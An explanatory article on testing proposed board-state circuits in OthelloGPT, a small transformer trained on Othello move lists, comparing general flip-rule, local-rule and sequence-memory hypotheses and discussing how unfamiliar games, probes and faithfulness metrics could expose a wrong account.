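# Testing proposed board-state circuits with unfamiliar move sequences

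## What is a board-state circuit, and which games are unfamiliar to it?

A board-state circuit is the set of components in a neural network that, according to the researchers who propose it, compute what stands on each square of a game board from the moves so far. The networks studied are small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, trained only on lists of moves to predict the next one. Their training data includes neither pictures of the board nor the rules. Several groups have found that such networks still come to encode the position square by square, and a few have also proposed which components compute it.

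An account like that describes an algorithm, so it implies how the network should behave on games outside the training data as well as inside it. Unfamiliar games should therefore be a good way to detect a wrong account. How good depends on what "unfamiliar" means, and deciding that takes some knowledge of the game, the data and the network's internals.

### The rules of Othello

Most of the work concerns Othello, which two players, Black and White, play on an 8×8 board. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player moves by placing a disc so that it brackets a horizontal, vertical or diagonal row of one or more opposing discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The player must then flip every disc bracketed this way, in all directions.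 Other discs that end up sandwiched because of these flips stay as they are, because only rows that start from the new disc count.

A player who can bracket an opposing disc must move, and otherwise forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither side can move, which sometimes happens before the board is full. Four squares are filled at the start and discs never leave their squares, so a game lasts at most 60 moves.

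The Federation's sample game shows why tracking the board from the moves is awkward. Black opens at C4 and turns the white disc on D4 black. White answers at C3 and turns the same disc back along a diagonal. D4 has changed colour twice in two moves, but the written record lists only the squares played, "C4, C3".

### OthelloGPT and its two training sets

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained OthelloGPT, the network that nearly everyone has studied since. It has 8 layers, each with 8 attention heads, and a width of 512. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) puts its size at 25.3 million parameters, which is tiny compared with language models. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four centre squares need none). It takes up to 59 moves and, after each one, assigns a probability to every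 possible next move.

Li and colleagues trained two versions. The random-play model learned from 20 million computer-generated games in which both sides make legal moves at random. The championship model learned from games between strong human players, taken from two online collections of 7,605 and 132,921 games. Li and colleagues kept a fifth of these games for validation and used the remaining 112,000 or so for training.

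Their basic measure is the legal-move error rate, the share of positions in which the model's top prediction is an illegal move. The random-play model had an error rate of 0.01 per cent on random-play validation games, and the championship model had 5.17 per cent on championship validation games. An untrained network had an error rate of 93.29 per cent.

The championship model's higher error rate is probably due more to a shortage of games than to the style of play, since the random-play model had well over a hundred times as many games. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, retrained seven kinds of language model on varying amounts of the same data. Their GPT-2, starting from scratch, had an error rate of 26.8 per cent after 20,000 random games and 17.7 per cent after 20,000 championship games. Its error rate was still 10.4 per cent with 2 million random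 games and fell below 0.1 per cent only with the full set. Any comparison between the two original models is therefore affected by the difference in the amount of training data.

### What goes on between the moves and the prediction

For each move in the list the network keeps a running vector of 512 numbers, the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the move itself, and each layer then adds to it twice. The attention heads go first: they take information from the vectors at this and earlier moves and add it in. They are the only route from one move's vector to another's. Next comes the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), a bank of 2,048 neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the vector and adds an output of its own. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write the two steps roughly as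 follows:

x_mid = x + (sum of the eight heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer a linear map turns the vector into a score for each square.

OthelloGPT has to compute the board at every point of the game in parallel, by a shallow computation. In a long game it can't update a board after every move, as a programmer would, because there are up to 60 moves and only eight layers. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the blog post that came before the paper, Nanda wrote that it was not obvious how a transformer would do this. The proposed circuits try to explain how it does.

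Researchers find the board mainly with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from the residual stream. A linear probe for one square multiplies the residual stream's 512 numbers by three learned sets of weights, one each for black, white and empty, and picks the highest total. In 2022 Li and colleagues tried linear probes, but the error never fell below 20 per cent. A probe with a hidden layer cut the error to 1.7 per cent, and they concluded that the network encodes the board non-linearly.

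OthelloGPT predicts moves for both sides, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move. A year later Nanda and colleagues therefore replaced the colour labels with "mine", "theirs" and "empty", assigned from that player's point of view. Black discs are "mine" on odd-numbered moves, and white discs are "mine" on even-numbered ones. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, against about 75 per cent with the colour labels and 61.8 per cent for guessing each square's most common state at that stage of the game. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) got a similar result, 99 per cent, with linear probes of the same kind in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*.

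Relabelling matters so much because a linear probe cannot convert whose disc it is into the disc's colour. Suppose a direction in the residual stream is positive when the disc on D1 belongs to the player about to move, and negative when it belongs to the opponent. Positive then means black on Black's turns and white on White's turns, so the sign that indicates black reverses with every move. Recovering the colour requires an exclusive-or of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A linear probe cannot compute this, but a probe with a hidden layer can, and Nanda guesses that the 2022 probe was doing so.

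The odd-and-even rule has a small hole in it, which matters for unusual games. It assumes that the players alternate. After a forfeited turn they do not, and a vocabulary of 60 squares has no word for a pass, so from then on the rule would swap "mine" and "theirs". (Nanda counts a 61st token, "for passing"; the two descriptions do not agree.)

### From a readable board to a circuit

High probe accuracy shows only that the board can be read from the residual stream. The information might be a by-product that the network doesn't use to predict moves. A powerful enough probe could even recover the list of moves and compute the board itself, in which case the network need not contain the board at all. Li and colleagues partly addressed this second concern by applying the same non-linear probe to an untrained network. It was still wrong on about 26 per cent of squares, so the probe was not computing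 the board entirely by itself.

That the model uses the board is a separate claim, and testing it requires an intervention. In an edit, researchers directly change the residual stream so that it encodes a different board, then check whether the predicted moves change to match. Li and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues all report that the moves mostly do.

Neither result identifies what computed the board. To claim a circuit, a researcher has to name the heads or neurons, state what each one contributes, and show that the contributions add up to the board that the probe reads. Nanda and colleagues did this for the easiest part of the problem, distinguishing empty squares from occupied ones. A square outside the centre is empty exactly when no earlier move was played there. They found that attention heads in the first layer send later positions a signal for each square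 already played, and that this signal points almost opposite to the probe's "empty" direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86 (−1 would be exact opposition). A probe distinguished empty from occupied squares with 76.8 per cent accuracy before the first attention step and 98.9 per cent straight after it.

This is a small example of a board-state circuit. It leaves out which player owns each disc, which depends on flips and is where the rival proposals differ. But it shows what a circuit claim adds to an accuracy figure. If those heads only register which squares appear in the game record, they should do so for any sequence of moves, including odd or illegal ones. An accuracy of 99.6 per cent on ordinary random games does not imply this. Nanda and colleagues ran their checks on ordinary legal games, so they did not test the prediction for strange ones.

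### Why a new game is not enough

The obvious way to test whether a model has learned more than its training games is to give it a game it was not trained on. In Othello, almost any game we choose will meet this condition.

*Number of possible Reversi games at the end of the n-th ply* (Brobecker, 2006) lists the number of legal move sequences in Othello, formerly called Reversi, after each ply (one move by one player). There are 24,571,056 after ten moves. Yamana's *Egaroucid Technical Explanation*, the documentation of an Othello-playing program, gives 24,571,284. The difference of 228 probably comes from games that are already over after nine moves, which Yamana's method still counts at depth ten. Both totals are slightly larger than the number of games the random-play model trained on.

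So even if every training game had opened differently, at least 4.5 million ten-move openings would have been missing. The number of legal sequences grows quickly after that, as the table shows. The third column gives the largest share of legal sequences that 20 million games could contain. The last column comes from Brobecker's *Number of different Othello positions at the end of the n-th ply* (2006).

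| Moves played | Legal sequences | Most that training could cover | Different boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,005,288 | all | 1,743,560 |
| 10 | 24,571,056 | 81% | 11,922,442 |
| 11 | 212,258,216 | 9.4% | 80,209,268 |
| 12 | 1,939,879,668 | 1.0% | 562,280,115 |
| 13 | 18,429,618,408 | 0.11% | 3,772,081,046 |

There are about 184 billion possible sequences of fourteen moves, over 9,000 for every training game. Random play reaches some openings more often than others, so a test game is somewhat more likely to begin with the same moves as a training game than it would be if all sequences were equally likely. Even so, hardly any test games will still match a training game by move fifteen, and a full game continues for another 45 moves.

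The ordinary validation score of 0.01 per cent was therefore already measured mostly on sequences absent from the training data. This rules out the idea that the model looks up whole games, but little else, because a model that pieced together shorter memorised runs, or used many rules that each work for a few squares, might score just as well on games from the same random generator.

A new sequence also doesn't have to produce a new board, because different orders of moves often lead to the same position. There are about two sequences per board after ten moves and nearly five after thirteen. Li and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They wanted to rule out memory of the input, which consists only of moves, so repeated boards did no harm. Repeated boards would be a problem when testing a circuit's arithmetic on unusual positions.

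Low probability is no better as a criterion. If each player picks at random among the legal moves, the probability of a game is 1/b₁ × 1/b₂ × 1/b₃ and so on, where b is the number of legal moves at each turn. Yamana puts that number at around ten for most of the game. Every legal game therefore has some chance of turning up, and every full-length game has a chance so small that one is about as surprising as another. (Li and colleagues describe their procedure a little differently, as sampling finished games evenly from the tree of all games, but that too leaves no legal game out.)

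So the tester has to specify what is rare about a sequence, and it has to be a feature that many games could share. A feature that occurs in one random game in a million should appear in about 20 of the 20 million training games, while one that occurs in one game in a billion most likely appears in none. A very early forfeited turn would qualify, because Yamana's counts with and without passes first differ at nine moves, by only 32 sequences in three million. Other candidates are an unusually long row of flips or a disc that is flipped many times. It helps to choose a feature that should cause a proposed circuit to make errors.

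### Five ways for a game to be unfamiliar

An experimenter can withhold a sequence by removing every game with a certain feature from the training data. Li and colleagues removed all games that began with one of Black's four possible first moves, C5 in their notation (their board is a mirror image of the Federation's), which eliminated a quarter of the game tree. The retrained model's error rate was 0.02 per cent. This experiment tested the model's behaviour and did not examine a named circuit.

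Researchers can search for rare but legal sequences, or steer games towards them, without retraining the model. Which sequences are rare depends on the model. Almost any random game is unfamiliar to the championship model, because strong players avoid most legal moves. Even if they didn't, its 112,000 training games could cover less than half a per cent of the ten-move openings.

A game can also be unfamiliar because it is longer than any in training. Othello is of limited use for testing this because a game has at most 60 moves, and OthelloGPT accepts only the first 59 as input. Researchers can test how OthelloGPT does late in a game, but to test longer games than those in training, they have to use chess or models trained on shortened games.

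Illegal moves are entirely outside the training distribution. Cao and colleagues divide them into discs placed on an occupied square and discs placed on an empty square without bracketing any opposing discs. They treat moves that would have been legal for the opponent as a special case of the second kind. The rules define the board and whose turn it is after a legal move but not after an illegal one, so the tester has to decide what counts as the right answer before marking the model wrong.

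Last, a sequence may imply an unreachable board, an arrangement of discs that no legal game can produce. Examples include a board with an empty centre square and one with a separate island of discs, since every new disc has to touch one already there. Illegal moves can lead to such boards, though later flips may make the board reachable again. An edit can also impose an unreachable board directly, without a sequence of moves. The components that normally compute the board from the moves then play no part in producing it, so the test examines how the model uses a board rather than the circuit that computes one.

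## What do the rival algorithms predict for unfamiliar games?

The obvious way to follow a game of Othello is to replay it from the four starting discs, placing each new disc and flipping the discs it brackets. A circuit that worked like this would get every legal game right, however unfamiliar, because the same step works on every board. OthelloGPT almost certainly doesn't do this, because it has too few layers. The methods it might use instead should each fail on different kinds of game.

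### Why eight layers cannot replay sixty moves

Each step of a replay needs the result of the step before it. Which discs move 30 flips depends on the board after move 29, which depends on the board after move 28, and so on back to the start. In any layer, attention can fetch from earlier moves only what the layers below have already computed. If the board after move 29 is complete at the end of layer 5, attention cannot copy it to the vector for move 30 until layer 6.

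Replay completes at most one more move per layer. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, call this a "sequential algorithm". The vector for move t holds only that move until layer t, where the network combines it with the finished state from move t − 1. After l layers, the first l states are correct, or l/T of the states in a game of T moves. For eight layers and 59 moves, that is about 14 per cent. Nanda and colleagues make the same point in a footnote. Yet their probes read nearly every square correctly, many more than they could if the network lost track of the board after the eighth move.

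In a variant of replay, each layer takes the board from the layer below and applies one more move. The update is simple from the point of view of the player about to move. The opponent's discs stay the opponent's, the player's own discs become the opponent's if the last move flipped them, and the square just played belongs to the opponent. OthelloGPT does encode which discs the last move flipped. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect this, and it reached an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 97 per cent at its best layer. When they subtracted the "flipped" signal for one disc, the model mostly predicted moves as if the flip had not happened. Measured against the board without that flip, it made 0.49 errors on average, compared with 1.69 before the edit. So the network encodes the difference between one board and the next, but eight layers are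 too few to apply 59 differences one after another.

Perhaps each layer could handle seven or eight moves at once. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) note that the width required grows exponentially with the number of moves handled together, unless the network exploits some structure in the problem. With about ten legal moves per turn, a single Othello board has about ten million seven-move continuations, far more than the 2,048 neurons in each layer of OthelloGPT.

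Each layer of a transformer also processes every move in the game at the same time. Suppose that some neurons in layer 3 work out which discs a move flips. To get move 30 right, they need the colours on the board just before it. Those colours depend on what the same neurons compute for moves 1 to 29, which isn't available when layer 3 starts. Any colours that the network copies from earlier moves must therefore be partly finished, and later layers have to correct them. This constrains every method a transformer could use, including the general flip rule and local rules described below.

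### What a shallow network can compute instead

Besides replay, there are exact methods that Liu and colleagues call shortcuts. They studied semiautomata, systems with a finite set of states and a fixed rule for how each input changes the state. Othello is a semiautomaton if the state includes whose turn it is. They proved that a transformer can track any semiautomaton over T steps with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of T.

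The algorithm combines moves before applying them to a board. One layer works out the joint effect of each pair of neighbouring moves, the next combines pairs into fours, and so on. Six rounds of doubling cover 64 moves, so depth alone would not rule this out for OthelloGPT. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) also gives six layers as the expected threshold for 64 steps. In its experiments, more than half of the systems reached the target accuracy, though not always at six layers, and some did not reach it even with the deepest network tried.

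The difficulty is width. In the proof by Liu and colleagues, the residual stream's width grows in proportion to the number of states, and the MLP's width grows with the square of that number. Othello has 3.8 billion possible boards after just thirteen moves, and OthelloGPT's residual stream has 512 numbers. The network would need a much more compact way to represent the joint effect of several moves, and it isn't obvious that one exists. The joint effect of two Othello moves depends on the discs already lying between them and the edge of the board, whereas two shuffles of a pack of cards combine into the same single shuffle whatever order the cards started in.

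The theorem still matters for testing, because shortcuts can fail where replay would not. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 semiautomata with sequences of 100 steps, and the best run for each was more than 99 per cent accurate on new sequences of the same kind. One task was parity, where the network reports whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s. Half the training inputs were 1s, and accuracy dropped as the share of 1s moved away from a half and dropped sharply on longer sequences. The transformer probably counts the 1s and then converts the count into odd or even, so it fails on counts that were rare in training. A recurrent network, which carries a running state from step to step, kept perfect accuracy.

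Tracking a disc's colour in Othello is also a parity problem, because the colour depends on whether the disc has flipped an odd or even number of times since it was placed. If a board-state circuit counted flips, it should make errors on discs that flip unusually often, even in a short and otherwise ordinary game. This prediction is an inference from the parity result, and Liu and colleagues did not test it. More generally, which games are unfamiliar to a circuit depends on the intermediate quantity it computes.

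Li, Guo and Andreas trained language models to follow three or five objects through 100 shuffles, then looked inside the models for signs of each method. They trained probes and copied parts of the residual stream from one run into another to see how far information had travelled by each layer. The share of positions with a readable final state should grow by equal steps from layer to layer under replay, but double with each layer under the pairing method. They found no evidence of replay. Some models matched the pairing method, while others first computed a parity for the whole sequence and then filled in the rest by pairing.

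Both kinds of model were perfectly accurate up to roughly the training length, after which their accuracy fell steeply, although the pure pairing models tended to stay accurate for longer. In the parity models, the parity stayed correct for longer than the full answer. Long sequences therefore separated two methods that looked the same on ordinary ones. Models that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes learned different methods, so a circuit found in the released OthelloGPT might be missing from a second copy trained the same way. Li, Guo and Andreas point out that the internal marks of a method are necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses it.

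Chess is at least as demanding. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proved that tracking a chess board from its moves is among the hardest problems in NC¹, roughly the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. Under a standard conjecture, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can do this correctly for games of every length. The proof uses a specially constructed starting position and ignores draws by repetition, and a limit on ever longer games implies little about games of 60 moves. But it does imply that we should expect any chess circuit to fail on some very long games.

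Some evidence from real chess games suggests that the ability to replay helps. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, trained networks on 10 million human games to output the exact board. Recurrent networks strongly outperformed a transformer at about 3 and 8 million parameters, and those with simpler update mechanisms generally did worse on unfamiliar positions. These are tests of behaviour, and the networks learned from the boards themselves, which OthelloGPT never saw.

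### General rule, local rules or memory?

Three hypotheses remain for OthelloGPT. The general flip rule assumes that attention heads copy each disc's owner from earlier moves and one mechanism then decides which discs the new move flips. Under this hypothesis, neurons detect a row of opposing discs with a disc of the mover's colour at the far end, applying the same criterion everywhere, and later layers repeat the process with more accurate disc colours. Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. This would suit copying, because "mine" two moves ago still means "mine", while "mine" one move ago now means "theirs". *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) also gives the copying half some support, as it describes circuits that carry changes of ownership from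 move to move.

Under the local-rules hypothesis, the model uses many separate detectors, each tied to particular squares. Singh and colleagues recount an example in which a neuron responds when someone has just played A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, regardless of who owns those two squares, and pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". Such a rule is often right, and when it is wrong, other rules have to outweigh it.

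Singh and colleagues tried to describe each neuron with a decision tree of up to four successive yes-or-no questions about the board. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, which is good evidence for local rules somewhere in the network. But the neurons that fit best are in layers 5 and 6, which mainly turn a finished board into legal moves. The earlier layers, which build the board, seem to work in a more distributed way. A poor fit also doesn't show that a neuron follows no rule, because four questions are too few to confirm that a move flips three discs in a line. That requires checking five squares: the one just played, the three discs and the disc at the far end.

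The contrast between these two hypotheses is less sharp than it can sound. A transformer reuses its weights from one move to the next but not from one square to another, so even a general rule needs a separate copy for each part of the board. OthelloGPT also has plenty of room for local rules. If we define a line flip by the square played, the direction and the number of discs flipped, there are 960 of them over the 60 playable squares, and the model has 16,384 neurons. A complete and accurate set of local rules would behave exactly like a general rule, so unfamiliar games can distinguish the two only if the set has gaps or some of its rules are inaccurate.

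With sequence memory, the model would predict moves without representing the board. It would use runs of moves that it saw in training, perhaps combined with a list of the squares already taken. Since whole games almost never recur, the runs must be short or approximate. Cao and colleagues think that the championship model probably relies on such statistics.

### Does work at earlier moves matter?

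The general flip rule depends on the network computing a board state at earlier positions and using it at later ones. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, tested how much this matters by training a "myopic" Othello model alongside an ordinary one. The myopic model can still attend to earlier moves, but training adjusts the computation at each position only to improve the prediction at that position. When the model makes a bad prediction at move 30, for example, training adjusts the computation at move 30 but not the computation at move 10 that move 30 draws on.

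The myopic model trained less stably and never matched the ordinary model's performance, and probes recovered the board from it much less well. This suggests that OthelloGPT's board depends on earlier positions computing information for later ones to use, which counts against any account where each position works out the board from the raw moves alone. The result doesn't help us choose between a general rule and local rules, because both can use colours computed earlier. It is only weak evidence against sequence memory, since recognising a run of moves may also depend on information passed between positions over several layers. The models had six layers and a width of 256, and Rofin and colleagues trained with a single random seed. They compared performance and probe scores but did not test a named circuit.

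A second result from the same experiments is more helpful for choosing test games. Rofin and colleagues called a disc useful if changing its colour would change the set of legal next moves. Probes read useful discs better than idle ones, whose colour doesn't affect those moves, and the gap grew in deeper layers. The direct training signal from the next move helped the network learn the useful discs, but its contribution for idle discs was indistinguishable from zero. The network learned idle discs only because they might matter later or because the same weights serve other positions. A game in which the colour of a long-idle disc starts to determine whether a move is legal might therefore be a harder test than one that only looks strange.

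### Where the predictions differ

The table lists what each hypothesis predicts for seven kinds of unfamiliar game. Most entries are inferences from the definitions, but the researchers who found the A4 rule stated the two marked with an asterisk.

| Unfamiliar feature | General flip rule | Local rules | Sequence memory | Which agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld opening | Correct | Correct, since other openings contain the same lines | Errors until the moves resemble a familiar run | General and local |
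| Long flip, or flips in several directions | Correct | Errors on rare lines only | Errors if the moves are rare, on any square | Local and memory, in part |
| Occupied line that is not bracketed | No flip | Push towards a false flip, unless other rules outvote it* | Depends on how familiar the moves are | None |
| Forfeited turn | "Mine" and "theirs" swap, unless the network detects the pass | The same | Errors if such passes were rare in training | General and local |
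| Pattern shifted across the board | Equally accurate everywhere | Accurate in some places only* | Depends on the moves, not the pattern | Local and memory, unless frequency is matched |
| Illegal move on an empty square | Disc added, nothing flips | Neighbouring discs may flip | No clear prediction | None |
| Position beyond training length | Errors | Errors | Errors | All three |

Testing a model on a withheld opening can provide evidence against sequence memory, but it can't distinguish a general rule from local rules. Removing every game that starts with C5 from the training data still leaves millions of games that together contain every common line of discs. Under either hypothesis, we would therefore expect the low error rate that Li, Hopkins and colleagues found in that experiment.

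Forfeited turns also do little to distinguish the two hypotheses. Heads that attend to every second move would copy the wrong owner after a pass, so a general rule and local rules would receive the same wrong colours. To correct this, the network has to detect that a player had no legal move, which requires a nearly complete representation of the board at an earlier position. The hypotheses might still differ in how quickly the network recovers, but neither is specific enough to predict this. In the models of Rofin and colleagues, a special token marks each pass, which removes the problem.

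Games longer than those in training are the least useful for telling the three hypotheses apart. A general rule can in principle apply to a game of any length, but a network that implements it has a fixed number of layers and has never trained on the later positions. Liu and colleagues and Li, Guo and Andreas found steep failures on other tasks, so an error at move 70 would be unsurprising under any of the hypotheses, and a success would be more informative.

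Long flips and shifted patterns are better tests if the tester controls for frequency. Only 36 of the 960 line flips turn over six discs, the most that fit in a line, and all of them start on the edge of the board. A model might do badly on them because they are long or because it has seldom seen them. A general rule predicts similar error rates for two lines of equal length, even if one is much rarer, as long as the copied colours are equally accurate. Local rules predict more errors on the rarer line.

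### An unbracketed line on a real board

Two short legal games show how an unbracketed line could expose a local rule. In the Federation's notation, the first is C4, C3, C2, B4, A4. Black's final move brackets the white discs on B4, C4 and D4 against a black disc on E4, and flips all three. The second game is C4, C3, D3, C5, B3, C2, B4, A4, and this time White plays A4. These are the occupied squares after the move:

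| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | | | White | | | |
| 3 | | White | White | Black | | |
| 4 | White | Black | Black | Black | Black | |
| 5 | | | White | White | White | |

White's move is legal because it traps the black disc on B3 diagonally between the new disc and the white disc on C2. It flips nothing along row 4, where black discs run from B4 to E4 and F4 is empty. A general flip rule leaves those discs black because there is no white disc at the far end of the row.

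Suppose the network has a local rule of the kind described above for this row. (Singh and colleagues number squares from 0, so their A4 is a different square from the Federation's.) Both games end with a move to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, so the rule pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards the colour of the player who has just moved. That is right in the first game but wrong for all three discs in the second.

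If nothing corrected the error, it would show up in the predicted moves. Black moves next and can legally play B2, which brackets B3 against B4 and C3 against D4. If B4, C4 and D4 were wrongly turned white, B2 would become illegal and B5, which is illegal on the real board, would become legal. A tester can therefore compare the probabilities the network assigns to B2 and B5 without examining its internals.

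But other rules may well correct the error. In such cases, the researchers who found the original rule saw the network get the colours right, but only in later layers. The final predictions would then match those of a general rule, and only probing the three discs layer by layer would reveal the difference. These two openings are also so short that both probably occurred several times in training, so even sequence memory could handle them. A harder test would put the same unbracketed row in the middle of a game, surrounded by an arrangement of discs that was rare in the training games.

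## What result would count as a failed prediction?

To judge an explanation of OthelloGPT, a tester has to compare the model's moves with what the explanation predicted, as well as with the rules of Othello. An illegal move can support an explanation that predicted it. For example, the local-rules hypothesis predicts errors on particular boards, and it becomes more credible if the model makes errors there. An explanation loses support if the model keeps predicting legal moves in a game where the proposed circuit should break down.

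The table gives an example of each combination. The bottom row uses the A4 rule described above, in the game where White plays A4 without bracketing the black discs in row 4. It assumes that no other rule corrects the mistake.

| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation predicts a correct result | Small gain for the explanation: a general flip rule predicts legal moves after the withheld C5 opening, and the model makes them | Loss for the explanation: a general flip rule predicts equal accuracy on two lines of equal length, but the model misses flips on the rarer one |
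| Explanation predicts an error | Loss for the explanation: the A4 rule predicts that the model will prefer B5, which is illegal, but it prefers B2, which is legal | Gain for the explanation: the model does prefer B5 to B2 |

The top-left example is the result from Li, Hopkins and colleagues, and the other three are hypothetical. The gain in the top-left example is small because local rules also predict legal moves after a withheld opening.

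A correct answer can count against an explanation, as happened with GPT-2 small, an early language model. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) retested a well-known circuit in the model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Earlier researchers had proposed that the circuit finds the names, removes any that appear twice and outputs the one left over. Nainani and colleagues inserted "Mary was happy", so that both names appeared twice and the proposed algorithm had no name left to output. The model still preferred Mary to John about 89 per cent of the time.

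Errors don't automatically support local rules either. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) suggest that their hypothesis could explain why the model's error rate is 0.01 per cent and not zero, perhaps because its rules handle some rare positions badly. But a general flip rule limited to eight layers might make occasional errors too, so errors support a local-rules account only if it identifies in advance the positions where they occur.

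### What to settle before running the model

The A4 rule is specific enough to turn into a prediction. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, the research note that describes the rule, claims that the model applies it "across all games". The prediction therefore covers every game in which someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, including games where the discs on B4 and C4 already belong to the player who has just moved or where nothing brackets them.

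The tester measures the probe's score for "theirs" on B4, C4 and D4 after the first two layers, where Lin and colleagues locate the rule. The prediction is that this score will rise, and a tester could require it to rise more than it does after a different legal move from the same position. The tester also has to write down the rival's prediction. A general flip rule predicts no such rise when nothing brackets the row, at least once the network represents the discs' colours correctly. If both accounts predict a rise, the tester should choose another game.

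The predicted size of a change matters because almost any change can fit a vague prediction. Nainani and colleagues measured GPT-2's preference for the right name as the difference between the two names' log probabilities. The extra sentence reduced this difference from 3.48 to 2.12. Someone who had predicted only that "performance will drop" could have claimed success, even though the proposed algorithm implied a complete breakdown.

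A prediction can just as easily leave out the direction of an effect. Lin and colleagues found neurons that detect lines of discs which make a particular move legal. Knocking out such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of that move by 1.5 per cent on average, but knocking them out in the final layer raised it by 15 per cent. Both results would have fit a prediction that these neurons "matter".

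A circuit may already do worse than the whole model on the task it was found for. In that case, doing worse on unfamiliar games counts as a failed prediction only if the gap is larger there. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested whether a circuit on its own did better than the whole model on at least half of the inputs, as we would expect if the two were equally good. None of the circuits that researchers had found in trained language models passed, and all but one did much worse than the whole model.

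Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show one way to set the threshold for failure. They wrote several variants of each of four standard language tasks, found a separate circuit for each variant, and tested each circuit on related variants. They counted a failure only when a circuit scored below the test variant's own circuit by more than the noise, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 showed transfer in both directions, 86 in only one direction and 7 in neither. Going by these figures, a circuit found on ordinary Othello games could easily fail on unusual ones, while a circuit found on unusual games might still work on ordinary ones.

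To test a circuit on its own, researchers disable the rest of the network, for example by replacing its outputs with zeros or with averages over other inputs. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), small changes in this procedure can greatly change a circuit's score. A tester who chooses the procedure after seeing the results can therefore often determine whether the circuit passes or fails.

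### Output, probed board and named components

An illegal move doesn't necessarily mean that the model has the wrong board state. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested chess models against an opponent that chose legal moves to make the board decoded by a probe as inaccurate as possible. When a model responded with an illegal move, they checked whether that move would have been legal on the decoded board. For a model trained on 16 million human games, only 19 per cent of the illegal moves would have been. The other 81 per cent were illegal even on the decoded board, so the errors in that board can't account for them.

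The share was 14 per cent for a model trained on 10 million random games and 39 per cent for one trained on 500,000. Balogh and Jelasity tested the models' moves and a probe rather than a named circuit, but their result suggests that a tester who looks only at illegal moves may blame a board-state circuit for errors that arise when the model uses the board state to choose a move.

A legal move combined with a wrong probed board is also hard to interpret. The error may concern a disc whose colour doesn't affect the next move. It may also depend on the layer probed. *Othello GPT* (2025) suggests that the model works out all the legal moves in parallel and no longer needs an accurate board afterwards. A probe of one of the last layers could then show errors in a board that the model has finished using. The tester should choose the layer using ordinary games and keep it for the unusual ones.

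A circuit claim can fail even when the model's move and the board state decoded by the probe are both correct. Suppose the named neurons stay inactive during a flip they are supposed to detect, yet the probe still decodes the disc's new colour correctly. Some other part of the network must have supplied the colour, so the explanation is wrong or incomplete for that game. Checking only the moves or the probe's output would not reveal this failure.

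If the A4 rule activates wrongly but later layers correct the colours, the final prediction may still be legal. This result supports the claim about the components, because the mistake appears in the predicted layer. A legal move counts against local rules only if their proponents predicted an error in the move itself, rather than just in an early layer.

### How good is 99 per cent?

Probe accuracy usually means the share of individual squares that the probe reads correctly. Cao and colleagues report 0.994 for a linear probe on layer 5. If errors on the 64 squares were independent, that probe would read every square correctly on about 68 per cent of boards (0.994⁶⁴).

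Errors in Othello are probably not independent, because missing one flip of three discs makes three squares wrong together. This concentrates the errors on fewer boards, so the share of perfect boards should be higher than 68 per cent. The average is 64 × 0.006, or 0.38 wrong squares per board, so at least 62 per cent of boards must be perfect however the errors are distributed. The upper limit is about 99 per cent. This range is too wide to be useful, so testers should count perfect boards directly.

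A second problem is that much of the board is easy to guess without computing any flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured how much, using 1,000 random games to train simple classifiers that predicted each square without simulating flips or having access to OthelloGPT. Their inputs were the move number, whether anyone had played on the square, which player had done so and how long ago. With the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", the classifiers reached 0.81 accuracy, compared with 0.986 for a linear probe on OthelloGPT. With black and white labels, they reached 0.80, higher than the linear probe's 0.745.

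Garg therefore measures a probe by how much of the remaining gap it closes:

share of gap = (probe accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

With the "mine" and "theirs" labels, the probe closes about 92 per cent of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy, which is good evidence that the model represents the effects of flips. If the probe's accuracy fell from 0.986 to 0.90 on unfamiliar games and the baseline stayed at 0.81, it would close only 47 per cent of the gap, about half as much as before, even though 0.90 would still look like a high score.

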